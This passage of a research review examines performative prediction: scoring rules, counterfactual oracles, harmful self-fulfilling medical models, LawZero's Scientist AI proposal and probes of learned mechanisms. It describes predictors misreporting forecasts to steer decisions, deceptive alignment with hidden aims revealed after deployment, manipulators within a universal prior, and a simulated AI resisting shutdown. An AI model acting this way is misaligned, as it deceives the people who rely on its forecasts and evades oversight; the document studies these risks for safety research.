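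The reward for steering disappears if training adjusts the forecast while treating the outcomes as given. Suppose the first model in the worked case publishes a forecast of 0. The event then happens 20% of the time, so a new model trained on that record reports 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises the frequency to 32%, so the next model reports 0.32. Later models report 0.392, 0.435 and so on, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5.

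Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the end point of this process performatively stable, meaning that no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining is certain to converge if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable probability forecast is a self-consistent one. They obtain similar results for gradient descent and for prediction markets in which each trader has little influence. They also cover no-regret learning, in which a forecaster's average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm with a no-regret guarantee converges to stability.

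The drawback is that nobody chooses which self-consistent forecast retraining reaches. In the bank example, starting from a forecast of 55% leads to 10%, while starting from 65% leads to 90%. The data can also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

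Some researchers doubt that self-consistency is the right goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. But these forecasts may be useless. In one example, publishing p gives the event a probability of p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.25, while publishing 0 has a score of 0.01 (lower is better).

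Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes, which Oesterheld and colleagues want to prevent. Accuracy can't settle the disagreement, because in this example publishing 1 also scores 0.01, although it makes the event almost certain instead of almost impossible. Someone has to say which outcome they want. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss can include such preferences. A model trained on that loss chooses between outcomes as well as predicting them, so its makers have to specify their values as carefully as they would for an agent.

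### Predictors that compete

Forecasts often change outcomes by influencing someone's decision. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each option, but this creates a new incentive to misreport. Suppose the river authority can afford one of two repairs to its flood gate. The first has a 50% chance of lasting the winter and the second 25%. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the authority chooses the first repair, and the predictor's expected penalty under the log score is 0.693. If it reports 20% for the first repair and an accurate 25% for the second, the authority chooses the second. The expected penalty then falls to 0.562, because the second repair's outcome is easier to predict.

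These probabilities come from work by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a single predictor from telling such lies. Hudson (2024) tries to overcome this result in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

Hudson uses two or more predictors and gives each one its ordinary score minus the average ordinary score of the others, so the results always add up to zero. A more predictable repair improves every predictor's ordinary score, so the gain cancels out. A predictor can improve its result only by being more accurate than the others about the repair that the authority chooses.

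The authority also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts, such as believing the more favourable one for each repair. If one predictor falsely gives the first repair 20% and its rival honestly gives 50%, the authority still chooses the first repair. The liar's expected penalty is 0.916 and the rival's is 0.693, so the liar loses by 0.223.

An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the authority picks the repair it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every predictor describes that repair accurately. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, all options alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

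The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. It allows some false forecasts about repairs the authority rejects, because nobody scores those forecasts. The options must also be specific. If "the first repair" leaves the choice of contractor open, forecasts can still influence that choice. In practice, the authority has to pay for at least two sets of forecasts that cover every option it might take.

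The experiments used a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately let models gain from their influence on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the user's benefit soon levelled off. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's benefit kept rising.

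A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring a model against an exact copy of itself reduced manipulation about as much as removing the effect of its forecasts on the decision. Hudson compares removing that effect to training only on historical data. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other worked faster and better. A developer who can train on historical data may therefore get much of the benefit without competition.

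### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody saw

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions, for forecasts that nobody sees. On random occasions, called erasures, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it with a proper scoring rule after the outcome occurs. On all other occasions, the oracle receives a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Because only hidden answers can earn the oracle a reward, and hidden answers can't influence the outcome, the oracle does best by reporting the true probability of the event in a world where nobody sees its forecast.

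Suppose the event in the worked case has a probability of 0.3 without a forecast. The oracle reports 0.3, but once people read this, the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. During training, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not.

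A forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published can still be what users need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to be self-negating. For example, an estimate of how many people a flood would kill without a warning is useful because publishing it can help prevent those deaths.

The main practical drawback is that the system learns only from hidden answers. If the river authority hid one forecast in 100, it would get three or four scored forecasts a year, and on those mornings it would have to manage the gate without one. It couldn't consult a second oracle either, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Questions must also have outcomes that a machine can check. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment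 after a hidden answer. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the system's model of the world, so no real answers need to be hidden, but its answers then depend on the quality of that model.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the idea to a model that only continues a sequence. A special marker in the sequence shows when an answer was hidden, and the model always predicts as if the marker had just appeared. Comparing its predictions with and without the marker shows how much publication matters. In the worked case, the predictions would be 0.3 with the marker and 0.5 without it. All these designs assume that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. Participants in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* think this assumption needs its own safeguard.

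### When ordinary training rewards influence

These remedies are necessary only if something rewards a model for changing outcomes, and training on a fixed archive does not. AIFS learned from records of past weather, which its predictions during training could not change.

Retraining on data that a model has influenced carries more risk, but the risk depends on how developers use the data. In the worked case, fitting each new model to the latest record moved forecasts towards 0.5 and did not reward extreme ones. Choosing between models by their scores after deployment can reward them. Suppose a company deploys a version that reports 0.5 in some cities and a version that reports 0 in others, then keeps the one with the lower (better) Brier score. It will keep the version that reports 0, which scores 0.20 against 0.25, even though that forecast is false and nobody meant to reward manipulation.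 Consequence-invariant training would rule this out, because the effects of using a model's predictions would never influence which model is selected.

Hudson lists such selection, including competition between companies, as one of four ways the incentive could arise. A model might also search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or developers might train powerful models by some method other than gradually adjusting parameters. Finally, a model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once it was deployed and recognised that it had some. A clean archive can't rule out this last possibility, because it depends on what the model has learned to aim for.

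### Medical forecasts that harm patients and look accurate

A model with no incentive to influence anything can still do harm if people use its forecasts to make bad decisions. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for the patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

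Suppose the hospital sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 70% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the second, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The hospital has always treated everyone, so the model learns to predict 70% for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 50%.

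| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.205 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a higher forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Both scores improve even though twenty more patients die, because the deaths have become easier to predict.

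A calibration test would detect the change, since only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast now survive. The usual response is to retrain the model. The new version would predict 70% and 20%, pass the calibration test, and improve the Brier score to 0.185. Its forecasts would be self-consistent but harmful, because the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from the only patients who benefit from it.

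Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove general results for a setting with one treatment and patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and they now treat only the group whose forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and no outcome is certain in either group. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the AUC can't fall after deployment. The policy harms patients if it withdraws a treatment that helped a group or introduces one that hurts it. Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on historical data, so good validation results can't show that a policy is safe. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

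A hospital that monitors only accuracy might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is saving lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict a disease in order to prevent it. Suppose a model divides patients into two equal groups with heart-attack risks of 10% and 30%. If doctors respond by treating the second group and halve its risk, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

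### Calibrated before and after deployment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it made no difference to outcomes. In each group, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the treatment has no effect. Requiring calibration at both times would therefore reject any model that improved outcomes.

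The proof is short. Suppose the model's forecast for a group is r. If it was calibrated before deployment, a fraction r of the group had the outcome, and if it is still calibrated, the same fraction has it now. The rate therefore hasn't changed. But

change in rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment,

so one of the two factors must be zero. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the share treated fell by 1 and the effect of treatment was 0.20, so survival fell by 0.20 and the original model couldn't stay calibrated.

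The argument depends on each group having its own forecast. If two groups of equal size shared a survival forecast of 40%, a new policy based on that forecast could raise survival to 50% in one group and lower it to 30% in the other. The model would still be calibrated because average survival would still be 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the decision policy with a randomised trial in which only some care-givers have access to the model. Comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups shows whether using the model helps. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other policies and general trends change at the same time.

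Developers can also build models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 40% with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing tumours, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones, so the hospital could see whom the treatment helps. But the hospital couldn't train that model on its own records, because it had treated everyone and had no outcomes for untreated patients.

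## Whether a model trained only to predict could acquire aims

The hospital's survival model harmed patients without aiming at anything. Some researchers also worry that training a more capable predictor for accuracy alone might produce a model that chooses some of its predictions for their effects.

### Predicting an agent and being one

An agent, in this sense, chooses its outputs for their effects. A predictor can describe agents without being one. Suppose a flood forecaster's data show that the river authority closes its gate whenever the forecast exceeds 5%. The forecaster can use that fact to predict whether the gate will close tomorrow. But if its evidence points to an 8% chance of a flood and it reports 4% to keep the gate open, it is acting as an agent.

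A pure predictor's report changes only when the evidence changes. The agent's report would also change if someone disconnected the gate, because reporting 4% would then achieve nothing. A single report of 4% isn't enough to tell which kind of system produced it.

There is little reason to think AIFS would acquire aims, because it receives maps of the atmosphere and has no data about the people who read its forecasts. The worry applies to models that learn from text or records of human behaviour, because that data describes people, their decisions and even the training of AI systems.

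### Many models fit the same data

Two models that make identical predictions on the training data have the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. One might simply estimate probabilities, while the other might have an unrelated aim and predict accurately because accurate models get deployed. Researchers call the latter case deceptive alignment. The two models' predictions might differ only after deployment, when a false forecast would serve the second model's aim.

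This shows that such a model is possible, but not that training would produce it. One reason it might is that predicting people who plan may require planning. Since no predictor can simulate a chess player's brain atom by atom, a more efficient way to predict the next move is to infer what the player is trying to do and search for moves that achieve it. The same kind of search helps predict text by engineers, lawyers and generals. The model searches for ways to achieve the aims of the person in the text, but the same planning machinery could be used to pursue some other aim.

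Commenters on the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* disagree about how likely a model trained only to predict is to become a consequentialist, meaning a system that picks its outputs for their results. One commenter summarises the case for worry, which is that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist because such systems are more general than rules of thumb. Another objects that this argument assumes an existing agent that is told to make its predictions match reality, whereas developers actually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate.

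The objection rules out assuming an agent from the start, but it only describes how training works, so the trained model could still contain a planner. Even so, a general ability to plan isn't an aim. A model that predicts chess players by searching for good moves for each of them isn't trying to make either one win.

A model could also acquire aims by imitation. People try to stay alive, gain influence and avoid blame, and their writing reflects this. A base model that continues a story about an AI facing shutdown may well write that the AI resists. On the simulator view, the drive to survive belongs to the character rather than the model. But if a developer connects the output to tools that send messages or run code, a simulated attempt to avoid shutdown has the same effects as a real one. The experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI gave mixed evidence on how far such text shapes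 a model's behaviour.

### Manipulators among the hypotheses

One argument for worry applies even to a perfect reasoner. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of its data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and these starting weights are called the universal prior. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and averages the forecasts of the rest by weight. No computer could fully implement it, but it is a standard model of ideal prediction.

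In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents within these hypotheses could manipulate the predictor. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If these beings worked out that a predictor somewhere treats part of their universe as a forecast, they could make that part match the predictor's past data exactly. They could then insert a false forecast when an important decision depended on it.

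The beings' influence depends on the length of their program. Suppose an honest explanation of the data takes 1,000 bits, many of which specify where in the universe the predictor's sensors are. The beings can publish their forecasts somewhere easy to describe and concentrate on predictors whose users face important decisions. If these choices shorten their program to 990 bits, it starts with 2¹⁰ (1,024) times the weight of the honest one. Both programs fit the past perfectly, so past data never reduce that advantage.

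Nobody knows the real lengths, and the honest program may well be shorter. The beings would also have to simulate our world accurately and want to influence it. A real network has far too little computing power to simulate a universe, so this exact scenario doesn't threaten current models. The scenario does show that using unlimited computing power to weigh explanations by simplicity and fit isn't obviously safe.

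### Whether the best possible predictor is safe

Researchers therefore disagree about whether prediction is aligned at its optimum, that is, whether a model with the lowest possible loss would be safe. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. A hidden aim that changed the model's forecasts would raise its expected loss, so a perfect predictor could not have such an aim.

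That argument covers only cases like those the loss measures. Many models can fit finite data equally well, and the universal-prior argument suggests that even an ideal way of choosing among them might favour manipulators. Acting on true probabilities can also be dangerous, as when a text predictor faithfully continues a manipulative author's text. When forecasts change outcomes, accuracy alone may not determine which forecast a model should give.

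### Why prediction may be the easiest case

Hubinger and colleagues, who proposed steering predictors with evidence, are less worried about hidden aims. They consider a simple prediction objective the easiest case they know of for getting a model that does what it was trained to do.

Their main reason is that prediction is a simple goal to specify. A deceptive model needs everything an honest predictor needs to model the world, plus an aim of its own and reasoning that connects good predictions to that aim. If training favours simpler models, these additions make a deceptive model less likely. A goal such as "help people in ways they would endorse" takes a great deal more to specify. A model with a simple aim of its own, which works out what its trainers want and supplies it, might then be simpler than one with the intended goal built in. Replacing the intended goal with a simpler aim saves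 much less complexity when the intended goal is prediction.

Timing may also help, because a model can learn a simple objective early in training, before it understands its own situation well enough to exploit it.

These are reasons to prefer prediction to other objectives, but they don't prove that it is safe. How much extra machinery deception requires also depends on the answer to the dispute about planning. If a good predictor of people already contains a planner, deception requires only an aim and a link between that aim and the planner.

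### Scientist AI and its definition of honesty

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to rule out hidden aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to two current training practices. Models learn to imitate people, which may carry over human drives, and further training then rewards their answers for the effect they have on human evaluators. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

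Bengio and colleagues define honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest predictor's answer may depend on the data, the starting assumptions and the type of model, but never on the answer's effects. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong. No calibration test can check this neutrality, so they try to secure it through the training process.

### Sorting text into facts and claims

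Before training, software would convert all the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements would be recorded as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a statement by a particular source, with the place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would enter the data as a true record of what the society wrote in 2025. The predictor would have to use all the evidence to judge whether the Earth actually does this.

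This changes what the model learns from a popular error. A base model repeats such an error as often as it appears in the training text. Suppose the new predictor first gives the claim a probability of 50%, and people would repeat the claim equally often whether or not it was true, because it makes a good story. The texts that repeat it are then no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 50%. If the predictor also sees a measurement that is 20 times as likely when the claim is false, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%.

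The conversion is also meant to prevent imitation. The model would learn from a threatening letter by explaining why someone wrote it, never by continuing it.

### The target and the training rule

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior. Calculating the posterior starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each possible causal explanation of the world. Each weight is then multiplied by how well that explanation accounts for the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that strongly favours short explanations, and they require a loss that is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is impossible in practice, so a second model, the Explainer, would generate relevant hypotheses for the predictor to evaluate and average over.

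In consequence-invariant training, the loss, the parameter updates and the choice between saved versions must not reward a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from results in the world and choosing the version with the smallest errors after deployment. Developers may still add outcomes observed after deployment to the data for a future model.

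The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The danger is that it could choose answers that make its forecasts come true, which LawZero compares to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose and throws the game to be right. The rule allows a model to predict the effects of its answers but never rewards it for causing them to make a forecast correct.

Bengio and colleagues also formalize the idea and illustrate it with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. The predictor publishes the probability that the number will go up, and people respond in a way that makes any published probability between 25% and 75% true. Suppose the predictor publishes 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Each forecast is exactly right, so the predictor is accurate and calibrated. It still behaves as if it had a goal, because its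 forecasts make the number drift to 10 and stay nearby.

Swapping left and right turns a predictor that steers towards 10 into one that steers towards −10. The prior treats left and right alike, so the training must treat these two predictors alike and can't prefer one for where the number ends up. A predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer to 10, but it could steer to 0, which the swap also leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues apply this symmetry requirement to the training and not to every predictor along the way, since a half-trained model will break such symmetries through ordinary errors.

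### The safety bound

Neutral training could still produce a dangerous model by accident, so the design adds a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

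Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond a set limit, compared with never releasing any prediction. They prove that

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound comes from grouping all possible predictors by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. After training, dangerous predictors therefore make up at most C × R of each group, and so at most C × R of all predictors.

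For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 100%, which guarantees nothing. The safety case therefore depends on dangerous predictors being rare and on training not favouring them. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute either the share or the multiplier.

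The bound doesn't cover harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, from people misusing accurate answers, or from agents that developers build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that harmful predictors would be rare is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 dangerous replies to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

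Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network are rarely independent, because the same parameters produce every answer. If one predictor in 10,000 had learned that a warm tone makes a reply safe, that single fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and at least 1 in 10,000 predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise in a technical appendix that dangerous predictors might no longer be rare if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

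Developers could test the assumption by training many models and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the assumption, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it, because it might have missed them.

### Does training favour them?

Consequence-invariant training removes any direct reward for causing harm, so Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small. They argue that training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as accuracy or coherence.

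Those who expect good predictors to be consequentialists would argue that if planning improves prediction, training will favour models that plan, even when nobody rewards the consequences. Such a model would be dangerous only if it also had an aim, but C could then be large even if the training rule was never broken.

Bengio and colleagues reply that an internal planner would either be detectable or increase the loss by staying hidden. The Explainer outputs its reasons as ordinary sentences, and the predictor gives each one a probability. A false but plausible chain of reasons should contradict other probabilities and raise the loss. The loss must also give a minimum weight to questions about harm. Widespread deception would then increase the loss substantially, but misjudging harm only in very rare situations would increase it very little.

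They acknowledge that they have only partly solved a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge. A network's output may differ from what it has worked out internally, which is a failure of sincerity in the sense used earlier. Requiring reasons in words helps only with knowledge that the network can put into words.

Anyone who doubts that C is small can rely on a weaker result about the end of training. If the predictor converges on the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the finished system is also safe. This result doesn't cover dangerous models that might arise during training, and it needs an assumption that the main safety case also makes. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee that even an honest system is safe, because many individually acceptable releases could together cause serious harm.

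### Does the posterior escape the universal-prior argument?

The proposed target closely resembles Solomonoff's predictor, since both weigh explanations by brevity and fit to the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can include hypotheses about malicious agents without having an objective of its own. If such a hypothesis came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the system to explain its data. The hypothesis would also predict harm from the agent, which would make the guardrail withhold more answers.

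This works well for an agent that the hypothesis describes as part of our world, but less well for Christiano's beings, who live inside the computation that produces the forecasts. They would also choose the answers to questions about harm, and could make those answers reassuring. The bound wouldn't reveal this, because it measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities. Bengio and colleagues instead assume a neutral prior and neutral data, so their safety case presupposes that manipulators don't dominate.

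A more ordinary gap is that the model might learn to treat "X is true" as "experts say X", because in many fields the data will contain thousands of claims and almost no direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the intended meaning of "true" because it must fit paraphrases, contradictions and measurements from many sources, but they describe this as a premise to test.

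### From predictor to agent

A predictor with no aims is easy to turn into an agent. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio explained that one can ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then use the answers to choose what to do. Bengio expects to extend the safety guarantees to such agents, but the published bound covers only the predictor. Someone could also remove the guardrail or tell the system to look after itself.

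Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter. Wiblin also questioned Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems, since AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods, and that the mathematics was not yet public.

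### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It lists what the software for sorting facts from claims must do but doesn't provide it. Bengio and colleagues suggest several experiments, such as checking whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the answer. They also suggest training an existing language model further on sorted data. That would be cheaper than training one from scratch, but the model would already have learned by imitation, so the result would be only indirect evidence about their design.

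LawZero's *Research* page includes one experimental study of existing language models. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed one sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence was affected. All the models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that notices this might be able to tell training from use. That would make deceptive alignment easier, but the study did not test whether any model had hidden aims.

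None of these publications describes a trained Scientist AI predictor. According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

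## Testing whether a simulator has learned the mechanism

Two models with the same training loss can differ in what they have learned about the world and in any aims they may have. Low error on familiar data shows that a simulator reproduces situations like those it learned from, but not how it does so, which matters once someone uses it under new conditions.

People often want simulators for that purpose. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting state until a weather model produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They suggest using such storms for emergency planning and insurance. The simulated storm never happened, so nobody can check it against an outcome, and anyone who plans for it has to trust that the model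 has learned how hurricanes work.

### One record with two explanations

Simulators of the climate show why the past can't settle the matter. Between 1981 and 2014 the land warmed by 0.96 °C, while the sea surface also warmed and carbon dioxide (CO₂) increased. Suppose a simulator predicts

land warming = a × S + b × C,

where S is the rise in sea temperature and C the rise in CO₂, each scaled to go from 0 to 1 over the period. If the two rose in step, every pair of numbers with a + b = 0.96 fits the record equally well. But if someone asks how much the land would warm if the sea warmed and CO₂ stayed fixed, the answer is a, which the record leaves open.

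Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, tested this on ACE2-ERA5, an AI climate model that receives both sea temperatures and CO₂. The model reproduced the warming of the land when given the real CO₂ record, but the land no longer warmed when CO₂ was fixed. In physics-based models, the land warmed by 0.90 °C with all influences included, and still warmed by 0.60 °C when only the sea changed. The two kinds of model produce similar results for the past but would make very different predictions for a future in which CO₂ and sea temperature no longer rise together.

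Baxter and colleagues found a plainer failure in another model, cBottle-1-3. Winds high above the equator reverse direction in a cycle of roughly two years. The model's winds correlated at 0.98 with the real ones up to 2014, when its training data ended, but at −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. Sea temperatures don't drive this cycle, so the model probably reproduced the record rather than the process behind it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), which compared climate models of this kind, also reports that they varied widely in how plausibly they responded to sea temperatures far outside the record.

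### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has learned a mechanism by examining how it learns something new. Many rules can fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those rules over others. A model that has learned a theory should tend to learn rules consistent with it.

Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions. Each training sequence lists moves to the left, moves to the right and pauses, always starting from position 1 at the left end. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave the walker at position 2, so under the proposed theory they lead to the same state. The probe works as follows:

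1. Label each position 0 or 1 at random, and make a dataset of 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset.
3. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Compare the copies' labels for other sequences. Two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label from every copy, and sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels.

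Vafa and colleagues tried this on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its top prediction for the next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An older network design, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of the pieces, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored no better than an untrained one. The trained models seemed to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, its board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had been trained only to predict the next move, and it had learned about as much of the board as that task required.

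### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later found the law of force that produces those ellipses and explains much else. For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets each. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

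For the probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law says is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used software to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three left out distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that received the true state.

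The fine-tuning data included two true force values from each test system, and under Newton's law even one is enough to work out the rest from the distances. The task was therefore possible, even though a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and so the orbit alone can't reveal the force. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula was still wrong (m₁/eʳ).

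These formulas summarise poor predictions, so the network needn't be calculating any of them. But they show that fine-tuning this model won't give a user accurate forces, however well it predicts orbits. The probe can test only a theory that someone has proposed, and a model that fails may be organised around a different theory. A good score is evidence that the model will adapt well to new tasks that depend on the same state. In Othello, models that scored better also learned new tasks about the board better. But a good score doesn't guarantee accuracy for states unlike those in the test.

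### Design choices that restored the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to particular design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own code, which started as random numbers. Before training, the codes for neighbouring intervals were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear formula that Liu and colleagues used to read positions from the codes had an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, a network can't compute distances, let alone forces.

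Using fewer intervals improved the map, and entering coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need to learn one. But with ordinary numbers, small errors built up until simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network more robust to its own errors. It then predicted better than the version with intervals, whatever the amount of data.

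It still hadn't learned Newton's law. It saw up to 100 past positions, enough to fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step h,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. When Liu and colleagues let the network see just two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity with an R² of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when it saw 100. The dimensions of the ellipse showed the opposite pattern, at about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100.

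The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have rejected the one that had learned the force.

This reply shows that transformers can learn the law, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew how gravity works. Their task was also easier, since every planet orbited the same sun and the network never had to learn the role of mass. The network's internal activity contains information about the force, but that doesn't show the network would use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues only speculate that such a network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

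### Disturbing the atmosphere

Weather models such as AIFS forecast from very short histories. To find out what these models have learned, researchers change the input state and compare the response with known physics.

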